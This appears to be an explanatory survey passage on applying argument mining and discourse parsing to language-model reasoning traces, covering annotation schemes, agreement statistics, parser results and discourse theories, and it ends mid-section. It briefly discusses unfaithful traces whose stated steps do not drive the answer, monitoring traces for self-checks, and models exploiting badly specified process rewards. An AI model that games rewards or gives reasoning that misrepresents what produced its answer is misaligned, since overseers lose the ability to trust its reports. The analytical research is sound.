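# Argument mining and discourse parsing for analysing the reasoning traces of language models

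## Reasoning traces and the problem of describing their structure

Argument mining and discourse parsing are two branches of computational linguistics. Argument mining identifies the claims in a text, the premises behind them, and which statements support or attack others. Discourse parsing identifies how clauses and sentences relate to each other, for example as cause, contrast or elaboration. Researchers developed both for text that people write, such as essays, news articles and debates. Some are now trying these methods, or similar ones, on the reasoning traces of language models. A trace consists of ordinary sentences, but a model produces it very differently from the way a person writes an essay, so these methods may not suit it.

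A language model is a program that writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. A reasoning trace is the text that the model writes before its final answer; "chain of thought" is the other common name. A reasoning model is a language model whose developers have trained it to write long traces before answering, usually by reinforcement learning: the model makes many attempts, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. Take the question "Pens cost £2 for 3; what do 12 cost?" and an invented trace that answers it:

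> (1) I need the price of 12 pens. (2) 12 divided by 3 is 3. (3) So 3 × 2 = £6. (4) Wait, 12 divided by 3 is 4. (5) So 4 × 2 = £8. (6) Check: 8/12 is about 0.67, and so is 2/3. (7) The answer is £8.

A person who wrote this on paper would probably cross out (2) and (3), but the model cannot delete what it has written and can only correct it by writing more. It chooses each token based on the question and everything it has written so far. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) defines a trace as a sequence of steps a₁, a₂, …, where the input to step t is the question together with all the steps before t. So when the model writes (5), its input contains both the statement that 12 divided by 3 is 3 and the statement that it is 4.

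### What training rewards

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a reasoning model. An early version, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, learned by reinforcement learning alone. Its prompt template specified one pair of tags for the reasoning and another for the answer. The reward gave equal weight to accuracy and format. The model earned the accuracy part when a program found its final answer correct, by comparing it with a known result or running code against tests, and the format part when it used the tags. Neither part depended on the content of the reasoning. During training, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a hard American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses also grew longer, although it received no reward for length.

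Developers sometimes reward the trace itself. R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese within a single trace, so for the later R1 model DeepSeek added a reward for the proportion of words in the target language, which slightly reduced performance. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes length penalties that differ between the model's effort settings. These rewards affect surface features of the text, such as language and length, whereas a process reward scores the intermediate steps. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares process rewards with rewards for the final answer. Final-answer rewards are easy to compute when a program can check the answer, but they do not show which step caused success or failure. Process rewards give denser feedback, but they take more effort to collect and are easier for a model to exploit if the developer specifies them badly.

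When the reward in the pens example is based on the final answer, the checking program only compares the £8 in (7) with the stored answer. The reward is therefore the same whether or not the trace includes (2) and (3), and whether (6) is a sensible check or gibberish. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes two problems. A trace may contain steps that a reader can easily verify but that play no part in producing the answer, or the answer may depend on steps too vague for anyone to verify. In both cases, describing the text is not enough to describe what led the model to its answer. Faithfulness is the degree to which the two descriptions match.

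### Which traces outsiders can read

In late 2026, whether researchers can obtain a model's reasoning trace depends on who developed the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone can run it and read everything it writes. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* (Franzen, 2026) reported one such release in September, under a licence that allows commercial use. Researchers don't always have to run the model themselves, because DeepSeek's online service returns the chain of thought in a separate field beside the answer, according to *Thinking Mode*, a documentation page for the company's V4 models.

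The leading American companies withhold the raw text of their models' reasoning. Anthropic's *Thinking*, which covers Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, states that no setting returns the raw chain of thought. Developers can get a summary written by a different model, but newer Claude models leave that field empty unless the developer requests it. OpenAI also withholds the raw reasoning of its models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, and provides summaries only on request. Google returns summaries for its Gemini 3 and 2.5 series. OpenAI and Google report how many tokens the hidden reasoning used, so outsiders can tell how long a trace was even though they can't read it.

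A summary is a poor substitute for the full trace in this kind of analysis. Anthropic describes its summaries as preserving the key ideas, which may be enough for a user who wants the gist. But a fair summary of the pens trace would be "12 pens make 4 groups of 3, at £2 each, so £8". This leaves out the false start, the correction and the check, and the summarising model chose any "so" or "because" that remains. An analyst who parsed it would therefore recover the structure of the summary rather than that of the trace.

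Published work therefore relies mostly on open-weight models. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) present a system for annotating traces that is the most detailed attempt so far to adapt discourse analysis to them. They studied three open-weight reasoning models: DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B. They expect other reasoning models to behave similarly because these three did. That is a reasonable guess, but outsiders cannot check it on closed models, and the three models studied are no longer close to the frontier.

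### What the structure is good for

One reason to use software to help analyse reasoning traces is their length. The pens trace has seven steps, but QwQ-32B's traces on AIME problems average about 456 steps in Lee and colleagues' annotation, which makes it impractical for a person to read many of them carefully.

Once the links between steps are known, an analyst can look for steps that nothing supports. The links also reduce the amount of text needed to judge each step. To decide whether a step was logically valid, Lee and colleagues gave the judging model only the earlier steps linked to it, instead of the whole trace. In the pens example, a model judging step (5) would need step (4) and the price in the question, and could ignore steps (2) and (3).

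Following the links between steps also shows how far an error spreads. The error in (2) reaches the £6 in (3) but goes no further, because (5) draws on (4). A step-by-step checker will correctly flag (2), but someone who stops there may conclude that the trace failed.

Structure also allows comparisons between models whose traces differ in wording and length. Lee and colleagues counted how often each pattern of two steps and the link between them occurred in each model's traces, then measured the distance between the resulting distributions, where 0 means identical. Two ordinary models, Qwen2.5-32B and DeepSeek-V3, were 0.083 apart. Their reasoning counterparts, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, were only 0.010 apart, although different companies had trained them from different starting points.

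Someone monitoring a model as it works may want to know where it checked itself, expressed doubt, or adopted an assumption and later treated it as fact. Searching for a list of suspicious words gives a first approximation, and a graph also shows what the doubt was about. Both are limited by how faithfully the trace reflects the model's reasoning. Du and colleagues found two self-checks in one trace that read almost alike, but one had no effect on the model's chance of reaching its final answer, while the other raised it from about 52% to about 94%.

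### Units, relations and graphs

A unit is the smallest stretch of text that receives a label, usually a clause or a sentence. *Llamipa* (2024), which presents a discourse parser, uses clauses or parts of clauses. Lee and colleagues start from sentences and split one only when its halves have different functions, such as stating a result and then announcing a plan to double-check it. Du and colleagues split the trace at every blank line. The same trace can therefore have quite different numbers of units under different methods, which affects every count based on those units.

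A relation is a labelled link between two units, such as support, attack or cause. An annotation scheme is the set of labels for units and relations, together with the rules for applying them. Schemes vary widely in size. *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues, 2026) uses two labels for units (premise and conclusion) and three for relations (support, attack and undercut). An undercut is an objection to the inference from premise to conclusion. Lee and colleagues use eight labels for units and fourteen for relations, including one linking a plan with the step that carries it out and another linking a result with the start of its verification.

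Argument mining and discourse parsing use similar steps. *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* (2026) describes a sequence in which a program splits the text into units, labels each one, decides which pairs are linked, and identifies the type of each link. Discourse parsers also split the text, link the units and identify the types of links. Mistakes accumulate because a program that has split a sentence in the wrong place cannot link its parts correctly.

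The usual result for a trace is a directed acyclic graph. "Directed" means that each link runs one way, from one unit to another; "acyclic" means that no path of links ever leads back to where it began. One plausible graph of the pens trace has seven links:

| Link | What it records |
|---|---|
| (1) → (2) | a goal and the first step towards it |
| (2) → (3) | a reason and its result |
| (2) → (4) | a claim and its correction |
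| (4) → (5) | a reason and its result |
| (5) → (6) | a result and its check |
| (5) → (7) | a result and the final answer |
| (6) → (7) | a check and the answer it confirms |

Every link points forward in the text, so no loop can arise. Unit (7) has two incoming links, so the structure is a directed acyclic graph rather than a tree. Another careful reader might leave out (6) → (7), judging that the answer was already settled in (5), which would make the structure a tree. Disagreements like this are routine, so the field needs to quantify them.

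### Measuring accuracy and agreement

To score a program, researchers compare its output with a reference that people have made. Precision is the proportion of the program's proposals that are right. Recall is the proportion of the reference that the program found. Suppose that the table above is the reference and that a program proposes five links, four of which are in the table. Its precision is 4/5, or 0.80, and its recall is 4/7, or 0.57. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

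F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.80 × 0.57 / (0.80 + 0.57) ≈ 0.67

If a score counts a link only when its label is also right, and one of the four correct links has the wrong label, precision falls to 3/5, recall to 3/7 and F1 to 0.50. Readers therefore need to know whether a paper's reported score takes labels into account.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall and stays near the lower of the two, so a program can't score well by linking every pair of units. A trace of 456 units contains more than 100,000 pairs. Lee and colleagues found an average of 1.3 to 2.0 incoming links per unit, so perhaps 900 of those pairs are linked. A program that linked every pair would have perfect recall, but its precision would be below 1% and its F1 below 0.02.

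All this presupposes a reference worth matching. Inter-annotator agreement is the degree to which people who work independently choose the same labels, corrected for chance. The correction matters because two people who label at random will still coincide some of the time. Krippendorff's alpha makes it as follows:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two annotators sort the seven units of the pens trace into "calculation" and "other". Ann marks (2) to (5) as calculation, and Ben marks (2) to (6) because he counts the check. They differ on one unit in seven, so the observed disagreement is 0.143. Together they use "calculation" nine times and "other" five times. The expected disagreement is the probability that two labels drawn at random from those fourteen differ, which is 2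 × 9 × 5 / (14 × 13), or 0.495. Alpha is then 1 − 0.143/0.495, or 0.71, which is lower than the raw agreement of 86%. Cohen's kappa, the other common measure, subtracts expected from observed agreement and divides the result by 1 minus the expected agreement. It estimates chance from each annotator's own label frequencies instead of the pooled labels, and here gives 0.70.

The correction for chance makes a bigger difference for links, because most pairs of units have none. The seven units form 21 pairs, and seven of these are linked in the table. An annotator who marked no links would agree with the table on the other 14 pairs, or 67%. Alpha for the two sets of annotations is −0.17, which is worse than chance.

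Lee and colleagues report an alpha of 0.885 for unit labels and 0.919 for links, both above the 0.8 that they take as the threshold for high reliability. However, the four annotators were co-authors of the paper, so the result does not show that newcomers could apply the scheme from its written rules. All four also used units that one of them had marked out beforehand, so the figures do not measure disagreement about where units begin and end.

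The best automatic annotators reached an F1 of 0.865 for unit labels and 0.646 for links against that human reference. If precision and recall were about equal, roughly a third of the machine's links were wrong and it missed about a third of the human ones. The authors also corrected 30 automatic annotations by hand and scored the originals against the corrected versions, which gave 0.909 for labels and 0.869 for links. People who edit a draft tend to leave doubtful annotations unchanged, so the lower scores, which used human annotations made without a draft, are probably the better guide to how well a machine can annotate traces.

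## How argument mining finds claims, premises and their relations

Student essays are a common test bed for argument mining. In *Parsing Argumentation Structures in Persuasive Essays*, Stab and Gurevych (2017) labelled 402 essays from a website where students ask for feedback on their writing. The essays average 18 sentences, so an annotator can read a whole essay before deciding how its parts fit together. Stab and Gurevych also built a parser to recover this structure automatically. Large language models have since overtaken the type of classifier it used, but newer systems still have to perform the same four tasks, and researchers still test them on the same essays.

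### From a paragraph to a graph

Stab and Gurevych wrote a short essay in favour of cloning to illustrate their annotation scheme. One paragraph deals with an objection. In paraphrase, it runs:

> Admittedly, (a) armies could misuse cloning. For example, (b) they could alter genes to produce obedient soldiers. However, because (c) people everywhere share moral values, (d) such misuse is very unlikely.

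The parser first finds the argumentative units by labelling each word as the beginning of a unit, the continuation of one, or outside any unit. "Admittedly", "For example" and "However, because" fall outside, although they are useful clues later. Splitting the text at full stops would not work here, because the last sentence contains two units. Whole sentences can also fall outside, such as those that introduce the topic at the start of an essay. Almost a third of the text in the 402 essays belongs to no unit.

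Next, the parser classifies the units. A major claim states the author's position on the topic, here that cloning is an important technology. A claim is the central statement of one argument for or against that position, and a premise is a reason. In this paragraph, (a) is a claim and the rest are premises. Unit (d) is harder to classify because (c) supports it and it is also a reason against (a). Some theorists would call it both a claim and a premise, but Stab and Gurevych call it a premise so that each argument has exactly one claim.

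The parser then checks every ordered pair of units in the paragraph for a relation. The four units form 12 ordered pairs, and three are linked: (b) → (a), (c) → (d) and (d) → (a). Each arrow runs from a reason to the statement it bears on. Finally, the parser labels each relation as support or attack: (b) supports (a), (c) supports (d), and (d) attacks (a). It also labels claim (a) "against" because the claim opposes the major claim. The paragraph therefore defends cloning overall, although its first two sentences are about the dangers.

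*Designing and Analysing Argument Mining Pipelines* (Bhargava, Tonelli and Martín-Rodilla, 2026) reviewed 164 studies and found two main designs for argument mining systems. Some systems run separate steps in sequence, which lets researchers inspect the intermediate results. Others produce the whole structure in a single step, so that decisions about units and links can influence each other.

### How well people agree

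The essays contain 751 major claims, 1,506 claims and 3,832 premises. Attacks are rare, with 219 compared to 3,613 supports. Three annotators independently labelled 80 of the essays, and one of the three labelled the other 322.

Stab and Gurevych measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a relative of Cohen's kappa that allows more than two annotators. Kappa was 0.88 for major claims and 0.83 for premises, but only 0.64 for claims. When one annotator labelled a sentence as a claim, another agreed 52% of the time and chose "premise" 31% of the time. For relations, kappa was 0.71 for support and 0.74 for attack. These figures are lower than those Lee and colleagues reported for reasoning traces, but two of the three essay annotators had learned the task only by reading the 31-page guidelines. The essay figures are therefore better evidence of how consistently newcomers can apply a written scheme.

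Under this scheme, each essay forms a connected tree with the major claim at its root. Each premise has exactly one outgoing link, so the same reason cannot support two claims. Stab and Gurevych justify this on the grounds that essay writers usually take a position, collect claims for it, and then look for reasons behind each claim. The only study they knew of on how often a premise supports several claims found this in about 5% of arguments in political speeches.

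The scheme also does not distinguish convergent premises, which each support a claim independently, from linked premises, which support it only in combination. "Killing human beings is wrong" is no argument against abortion without the premise that a fetus is a human being, so the two premises are linked. Neither simplification suits a calculation. In the pens trace, the £8 follows from the number of groups and the price per group together, so these premises are linked. The step that states the £8 has two outgoing links, one to the check and one to the final answer.

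### Choosing the best tree

The parser begins with two classifiers, one that assigns a type to each unit and one that predicts whether each ordered pair of units is linked. Both use features that the researchers chose, such as a unit's position in its paragraph and nearby words like "therefore". Because the classifiers work separately, their outputs can conflict. In development tests, the link classifier left 37% of premises unlinked, although the scheme requires a link for every premise.

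To resolve such conflicts, the parser gives each possible link from unit i to unit j a weight:

weight(i → j) = ½ × L + ¼ × (Sⱼ − Sᵢ) + ¼ × C

L is 1 if the link classifier predicted this link and 0 if it did not. C is 1 if the type classifier labelled unit j as a claim and 0 if it did not. S is a claim score, which is high for units with many incoming links and few outgoing ones. In a paragraph of n units,

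Sᵢ = (predicted links into i − predicted links out of i + n − 1) / (all predicted links + n − 1)

The parser then uses integer linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to find the set of links with the highest total weight, leaving out major claims. Each unit can have at most one outgoing link and cannot link to itself. The links cannot form loops, and at least one unit in the paragraph must have no outgoing link. The result is one or more trees. Units without an outgoing link become claims and the rest become premises, even if the type classifier had labelled them differently.

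Suppose the type classifier correctly labels (a) as the only claim in the cloning paragraph, and the link classifier finds (b) → (a) and (d) → (a) but misses (c) → (d). The claim scores are then 1 for (a), 0.4 for (b) and (d), and 0.6 for (c). The two predicted links each have a weight of 0.90. For (c), a link to (a) has a weight of 0.35, while the correct link to (d) has a weight of −0.05. The parser therefore attaches (c), the premise about shared moral values, directly to (a), the claim about armies. If the link classifier had found (c) → (d), that link would have had a weight of 0.54, against 0.38 for (c) → (a), and the parser would have chosen it.

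The formula favours links that point to claims, so the parser tends to keep a chain of reasoning only if the link classifier detects it. On the 80 test essays, the parser recovered 35% of the 98 arguments that contained a chain. This is a serious weakness for texts made up mainly of chains, such as calculations.

Stab and Gurevych compared the parser with human annotators and with simple rules based on essay layout. One rule labels the first unit of each body paragraph as a claim and the rest as premises. Another links every unit to the first unit in its paragraph. A third treats everything in the second-to-last paragraph as an attack, because writing guides recommend putting opposing arguments there. The table gives F1 scores on the test essays. The score for unit types is a macro F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each label.

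| Task | Layout rule | Parser | Human annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit types | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Linked pairs | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Attacks | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.70 |

The parser started with the correct unit boundaries for all three tasks, so a complete run from raw text would score lower. Rules that use only an essay's layout, not its meaning, come within 0.09 of the parser on links, because 62% of body paragraphs begin with a claim. Position was also among the parser's most useful features. Reasoning traces don't have an essay's introduction, body paragraphs and conclusion, so a parser trained on essays would lose much of the information it relies on.

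### Richer descriptions of an argument

The term "premise" covers several things that philosophers separate. In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), for example, the British philosopher Stephen Toulmin divided an argument into six elements.

| Element | Role | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The conclusion | Harry is a British subject |
| Data | The facts behind it | Harry was born in Bermuda |
| Warrant | The rule that connects data to claim | People born in Bermuda are generally British subjects |
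| Backing | The grounds for the rule | The nationality laws |
| Qualifier | How firmly the claim holds | "Presumably" |
| Rebuttal | Exceptions to the rule | Unless both his parents were foreigners |

In the essay scheme, the data, warrant and backing would all be premises. Later writers use "rebuttal" differently from Toulmin. Pirozelli and colleagues use it for a direct challenge to a statement. If someone argues that it rained because the lawn is wet, a rebuttal in this sense is that the lawn is dry. Someone who replies that the sprinkler was on overnight is making an undercut, because they accept that the lawn is wet but explain it another way. Toulmin's rebuttal is closer to an undercut, since Harry's parents could be foreigners even though he was born in Bermuda. A later section covers researchers who now apply Toulmin's labels to reasoning traces.

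The Canadian philosopher Douglas Walton instead catalogued common patterns of everyday argument, which he called argumentation schemes. Each scheme comes with critical questions for testing arguments of that kind. The argument from expert opinion, for instance, has two premises: a person is an expert in some field, and that person asserts a statement within the field. The conclusion is that the statement is plausibly true. The critical questions are whether the person really is an expert, whether the statement belongs to that field, what exactly the person said, whether the expert is trustworthy, whether other experts agree, and what evidence the expert has. Other schemes cover arguments from analogy, from cause to effect, and from the bad consequences of an action.

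A program that recognised the scheme could therefore give an analyst a list of things to check. But schemes are difficult to annotate. AraucariaDB, an early collection of newspaper editorials, court summaries and other texts, includes labels for Walton's schemes, but Stab and Gurevych note that nobody knows how reliable its annotations are.

Both approaches also help describe what an author has left out. An enthymeme is an argument with an unstated premise. In the cloning paragraph, shared moral values make misuse unlikely only if people act on those values, which the paragraph never says. Toulmin would call this missing premise the warrant. Authors can also leave out the conclusion. Stab and Gurevych cite a study in which 48% of arguments in online discussions had no explicit claim. Their own parser can neither detect nor supply missing parts.

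Language models can at least propose unstated premises. Pirozelli and colleagues prompt a model to suggest them for each inference. Two annotators gave the results an average score of 2.86 out of 3 on short textbook arguments. But the method can add statements too obvious to include, and a plausible premise may not be one the author had in mind.

### What language models can do

Current models are good at judging whether a short text supports or opposes a given position. Pietroń, Tomski and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM-Based Argument Classification*, tested ten models, the strongest of which was GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model since replaced by newer ones. On arguments from debate websites, all either for or against a thesis, it was right 91.9% of the time. On the UKP corpus, a set of sentences about eight controversial topics, it was right 78.0% of the time. There it also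 had to recognise sentences that contain no argument. These make up about 56% of the corpus, so always answering "no argument" would be right about 56% of the time. The most common error across the models was to treat neutral sentences as arguments. This error could also be common in reasoning traces, which contain many sentences that only announce a plan or repeat the question.

Finding the units is much harder. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) combines 33 datasets into a benchmark of 46 tasks, which range from finding units to writing counterarguments. GPT-4.1 performed best of the eleven models tested. With four worked examples in the prompt, it averaged a macro F1 of 0.60 on argument mining tasks and 0.48 on judging the quality of arguments. Without any examples, it scored an F1 of 0.21 on marking the exact boundaries of units in online discussions. The best model that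 Ajjour and colleagues trained specifically for that task reached only 0.27. GPT-4.1 is well behind the best models of late 2026, so these scores probably understate what is now possible. But exact boundaries are partly a matter of convention, and a more capable model still has to learn which convention a dataset follows.

Training can make a large difference when the test resembles the training data. In *AMELIA*, Savingy and Yun (2025) trained a small open-weight model, Llama-3.1-8B, to label pairs of statements as support, attack or no relation, and its score rose from 28% to 87%. The test and training examples came from the same eight datasets, so the result does not show how the model would perform on a new kind of text. Versions trained on other argument mining tasks scored between 27% and 39% on relations, so training on those tasks helped little with this one.

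Rebuilding a whole argument requires all these abilities. Pirozelli and colleagues' system prompts a language model to list the units and choose the main conclusion. It then prompts the model to find the units that support or attack that conclusion, then the units that support or attack those, and so on. Each stage considers only units not yet placed, so no loops can form. On 42 textbook arguments, averaging about 330 characters each, the system identified the correct conclusion 92.5% of the time. Where it had found at least two of the right units, 81% of its links were correct.

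The same approach failed on the persuasive essays. Its F1 was 0.33 for units and 0.004 for links, while a system that Morio and colleagues published in 2022 had reached 0.85 and 0.56. The scores are low partly because a unit counts only if its boundaries match the reference exactly. Pirozelli and colleagues conclude that finding the units is the main bottleneck. Yet when they gave the system the correct units, its F1 for links rose only to 0.23, less than half the earlier system's score. On shorter medical abstracts, it reached 0.52 with the correct units, against 0.40 for the earlier system, but the two scores aren't directly comparable because the earlier system had to find the units itself. These results suggest that the method works on short, compact arguments and does worse as texts grow longer.

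Conversations are harder still. *Argument Structure Prediction in Online Conversations* (Bhargava, Tonelli and colleagues, 2026) tested trained models and prompted language models on three collections. Its scoring was more lenient, accepting units that overlapped the reference by half. Even so, no system found more than 24% of the relations in political debates from a BBC television programme. On conversations in which people worked together to solve a mystery, the best result was 8%. When a system paired the right units, it usually chose correctly between support and attack, so the main difficulty was deciding which units to pair. The models mostly linked neighbouring units, but a quarter of the relations in the mystery conversations joined units at least three sentences apart.

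The mystery conversations are probably the most similar of these texts to a reasoning trace. The speakers propose explanations, test them and abandon some, whereas an essay writer defends a position chosen in advance. The language models tested were fairly small, with 12 to 14 billion parameters, and the examples in their prompts came from the political debates. A larger model given examples from mystery conversations might do considerably better.

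### Learning datasets instead of arguments

A model may score highly because it recognises arguments in general, or only because it has learned patterns specific to one dataset. Feger, Boland and Dietze (2025) designed a test to distinguish these explanations in *Limited Generalizability in Argument Mining*. They reviewed 52 datasets and selected 17, including the persuasive essays, US presidential debates, medical abstracts, Wikipedia articles and tweets. They took 850 sentences with an argument and 850 without from each dataset, and the models only had to tell the two kinds apart. They tested BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, which are small language models that classify text instead of generating it, and WRAP, a similar model with extra training meant to help it recognise arguments on unfamiliar topics.

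Feger and colleagues trained each model on one dataset and tested it on all 17, which gave 289 combinations. When the training and test data came from the same dataset, the best macro F1 scores averaged 0.79. When they came from different datasets, 97% of the best scores were below that average, 62% were below 0.65, and 8% were below 0.5, which is roughly what random guessing would score if each kind of sentence were equally common.

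They then repeated the experiments after removing punctuation and function words, including "because", "therefore", "against" and "should". This deletes about half the words in a sentence and most of the signs that someone is arguing. For example, "They should increase more routes to make people transport more easily" becomes "increase routes people transport easily". If the models had learned how arguments work, their scores should have dropped sharply. BERT's average score over all 289 combinations fell from 0.58 to 0.56, and RoBERTa's stayed at 0.57. WRAP's fell the most, from 0.61 to 0.56, which suggests that its extra training had taught it something about the form of arguments. The other models seem to have relied mainly on content words, which show what a sentence is about.

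One dataset has the opposite problem. Its creators identified arguments by looking for five expressions, including "so", "if" and "but". One model trained on it scored 0.96 on the dataset's test sentences, but none scored above 0.63 on any other dataset. Without function words, the best score on this dataset fell to 0.59. The models had learned to find the five expressions, which don't reliably identify arguments in other datasets.

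The datasets also define arguments differently, so shortcuts are only part of the explanation. Some datasets count any sentence that contains a claim, while others require evidence or reasoning. A model that had learned one definition perfectly would still make errors on a dataset that used another. Training on several datasets helped a little. When Feger and colleagues trained each model on 16 datasets and tested it on the remaining one, average scores were between 0.63 and 0.66. On the persuasive essays, the best score was 0.69 for a model that had not been trained on them and 0.78 for one that had.

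The study covers small models and a simple task, and a large language model that follows written instructions does not necessarily learn patterns specific to one dataset. Still, a good score on essays or debates is weak evidence that a system will work on reasoning traces. Relying on content words would be especially harmful there, because a mistaken step and its correction often share nearly all of them. In the pens trace, "12 divided by 3 is 3" and "Wait, 12 divided by 3 is 4" differ only by one number and the word "wait".

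Using argument mining on traces therefore requires human-labelled traces, at least for testing. If researchers train and test a system on traces from the same model and the same kind of problem, it can score well by learning that model's phrasing or the vocabulary of a subject such as school mathematics. A stricter test would use traces from a model and a subject that were both absent from the training data.

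## How discourse parsing relates clauses and sentences

Argument mining sets aside text that is neither a claim nor a reason. Discourse parsing covers more kinds of relation, including time, condition and elaboration. Linguists have developed several schemes for it, which differ in how much of a text they cover and what shape the result can take. An invented passage of three clauses is enough to show the main differences:

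> (a) Ana missed her train. (b) Her alarm hadn't gone off. (c) But then a neighbour gave her a lift.

No word marks how (a) and (b) are related, but most readers will infer that the alarm explains the missed train. In (c), "then" and "but" signal separate relations. "Then" signals that the lift came after the missed train, and "but" signals that a reader would not have expected the lift to follow.

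### Rhetorical Structure Theory

The linguists William Mann and Sandra Thompson set out Rhetorical Structure Theory (RST) in 1988. An RST analysis joins neighbouring stretches of text into larger ones until a single tree covers the whole document. Most relations join a nucleus, which is more central to the writer's purpose, to a satellite, which adds something to the nucleus.

In the passage, (a) is a nucleus and (b) is a satellite that gives its cause. The pair (a–b) then joins (c). One annotator might label this link a concession with (c) as the nucleus, because the writer admits that Ana missed the train but stresses that she got a lift. Another might label it a sequence, a relation whose parts are equally important. The tree allows only one label per link, although the passage signals both relations.

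With the first label, deleting the satellites leaves only (c), which is a fair one-line summary. Zeldes, Aoyama and colleagues (2024) note in *eRST* that this property attracted early researchers in automatic summarisation. RST joins only neighbours, so its trees are also projective, meaning that no links cross when drawn above the text.

Mann and Thompson defined relations partly by the effect the writer intends to have on the reader. A writer who offers evidence thinks the reader may doubt the nucleus, and uses the satellite to make the nucleus more believable. A writer who gives a cause wants the reader to recognise that one event brought about another. "Ana must be out, because her lights are off" gives evidence, since the lights being off did not make her leave. The annotator therefore has to judge what the writer was plausibly trying to do, which may not be clear from the words alone.

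### The Penn Discourse Treebank

The Penn Discourse Treebank (PDTB) begins with connectives. If a word such as "because" or "however" links two spans of text, the annotator marks an explicit relation. Where adjacent sentences have no connective, the annotator considers which one would fit between them and marks an implicit relation. The passage about Ana contains three relations:

| Spans | Connective | Relation |
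|---|---|---|
| (a) and (b) | "because", supplied by the annotator | Cause |
| (a) and (c) | "but" | Concession |
| (a) and (c) | "then" | Order in time |

The scheme can handle "but then" because each connective has its own relation. It also limits each span to the minimum needed for the relation, so (b) is not part of the concession. *GDTB* (Liu, Aoyama and colleagues, 2024) describes the other categories in the current version. Phrases such as "this causes" and constructions such as "had I gone" (meaning "if I had gone") count as alternatives to a connective. Annotators can also record that two neighbouring sentences have no relation.

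PDTB does not combine these relations into a larger structure, so it cannot show how one paragraph relates to another. But it is easier to annotate than RST, and its English corpus contains more than 53,000 relations, of which about 24,000 are explicit and 22,000 are implicit.

Explicit and implicit relations differ in content as well as wording. *Joint Modeling of Entities and Discourse Relations for Coherence Assessment* (Liu and Strube, 2025) reports that causes made up 8% of the explicit relations but 24% of the implicit ones in the news articles used to train a parser. Searching those articles for "because" and "so" would therefore miss most of the causal links.

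### Segmented Discourse Representation Theory

Nicholas Asher and Alex Lascarides developed Segmented Discourse Representation Theory (SDRT), which they set out in a 2003 book. It represents a text as a graph in which more than one relation can link the same two units. Each relation is defined in formal logic, and the definition includes what the relation implies about the events described. One of their examples is "Max fell. John pushed him." If the second sentence explains the first, the push must have come before the fall, although the text mentions it later.

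SDRT also distinguishes subordinating relations from coordinating ones. Explanation is subordinating, so (b) adds detail beneath (a) without moving the story forward. Narration and contrast are coordinating, so they link (c) to (a) at the same level.

This distinction determines where the next unit can attach. Under the right-frontier constraint, a new unit can attach only to the most recent unit or to one above it in a chain of subordinating relations. The constraint gets its name from drawings of the graph, where these units lie along the right-hand edge. After (b), the next unit, (c), can attach to either (a) or (b). Once (c) attaches to (a) through a coordinating relation, later units can no longer attach to (a) or (b).

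Suppose that the passage continues:

> (d) The battery was flat.

The battery in Ana's alarm clock would make sense here, but (b) is no longer open. Readers are more likely to think of the neighbour's car, although a car with a flat battery could not have given anyone a lift. The constraint predicts this difficulty. *Testing SDRT's Right Frontier* (Afantenos and Asher, 2010) found that about 95% of attachments obeyed the constraint in about 100 documents annotated by people with no training in the theory.

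SDRT suits conversation better than the other schemes because it was designed to handle several speakers. *Japanese Discourse Structure Analysis Based on Segmented Discourse Representation Theory Using LLMs* (Tomisaki, Mikami and colleagues, 2026) applies it to chats between people building structures in the video game Minecraft. The graphs include the players' actions as units alongside their messages, so they can show that a player placed a block as a result of an instruction.

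### Enhanced RST

Enhanced RST (eRST) keeps the RST tree and adds links to it. For the passage about Ana, it would keep the concession between (a–b) and (c) and add a second link for the sequence. The annotator also marks the words or other features that signal each relation, here "but" and "then", so someone who disagrees with a label can see the evidence for it.

The extra links can also cross. If the fourth sentence, (d), were "The clock's battery was flat, by the way", it would explain (b). The link between (b) and (d) would then cross the one between (a) and (c), and an ordinary RST tree cannot represent crossing links. In eRST, the main tree still shows which parts are most central, and an extra link records the late explanation. A later section covers how often reasoning traces need such links.

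### Building a tree step by step

A common type of RST parser uses two actions. It reads the units in order and keeps a stack of the pieces it has built so far. "Shift" puts the next unit on the stack. "Reduce" joins the top two pieces and labels the result with a relation and a nucleus. The passage about Ana takes five steps:

| Step | Action | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shift | (a) |
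| 2 | Shift | (a), (b) |
| 3 | Reduce: cause, nucleus (a) | (a–b) |
| 4 | Shift | (a–b), (c) |
| 5 | Reduce: concession, nucleus (c) | (a–c) |

A text of n units takes n shifts and n − 1 reductions, but their order determines the tree. If the parser had shifted again at step 3, it would have had to join (b) to (c) first, pairing the alarm with the lift. Most of these parsers take the highest-scoring action at each step and never go back, so an early mistake can distort everything built on top of it. The number of possible binary trees also grows quickly, from two for three units to 4,862 for ten.

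*Worth Their Weights?* (Gessler and Zeldes, 2026) compares several ways of choosing the actions. In one design, a small neural network picks an action based on the top two pieces on the stack and the next unit. In another, a language model copies the document and inserts shift and reduce markers. The language model also determines where each unit ends, which other parsers leave to a separate program.

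### Scoring a tree

Researchers score a parser by comparing the spans in its tree with those in a reference tree made by a human. The tree above has two spans, (a–b) and (a–c). The span score counts the parser's spans that also appear in the reference tree, whatever their labels. For a span to count, the nuclearity score also requires the right nucleus, the relation score also requires the right relation, and the full score requires all three to match. If both trees have the same units, they also have the same number of spans, so precision, recall and F1 are equal.

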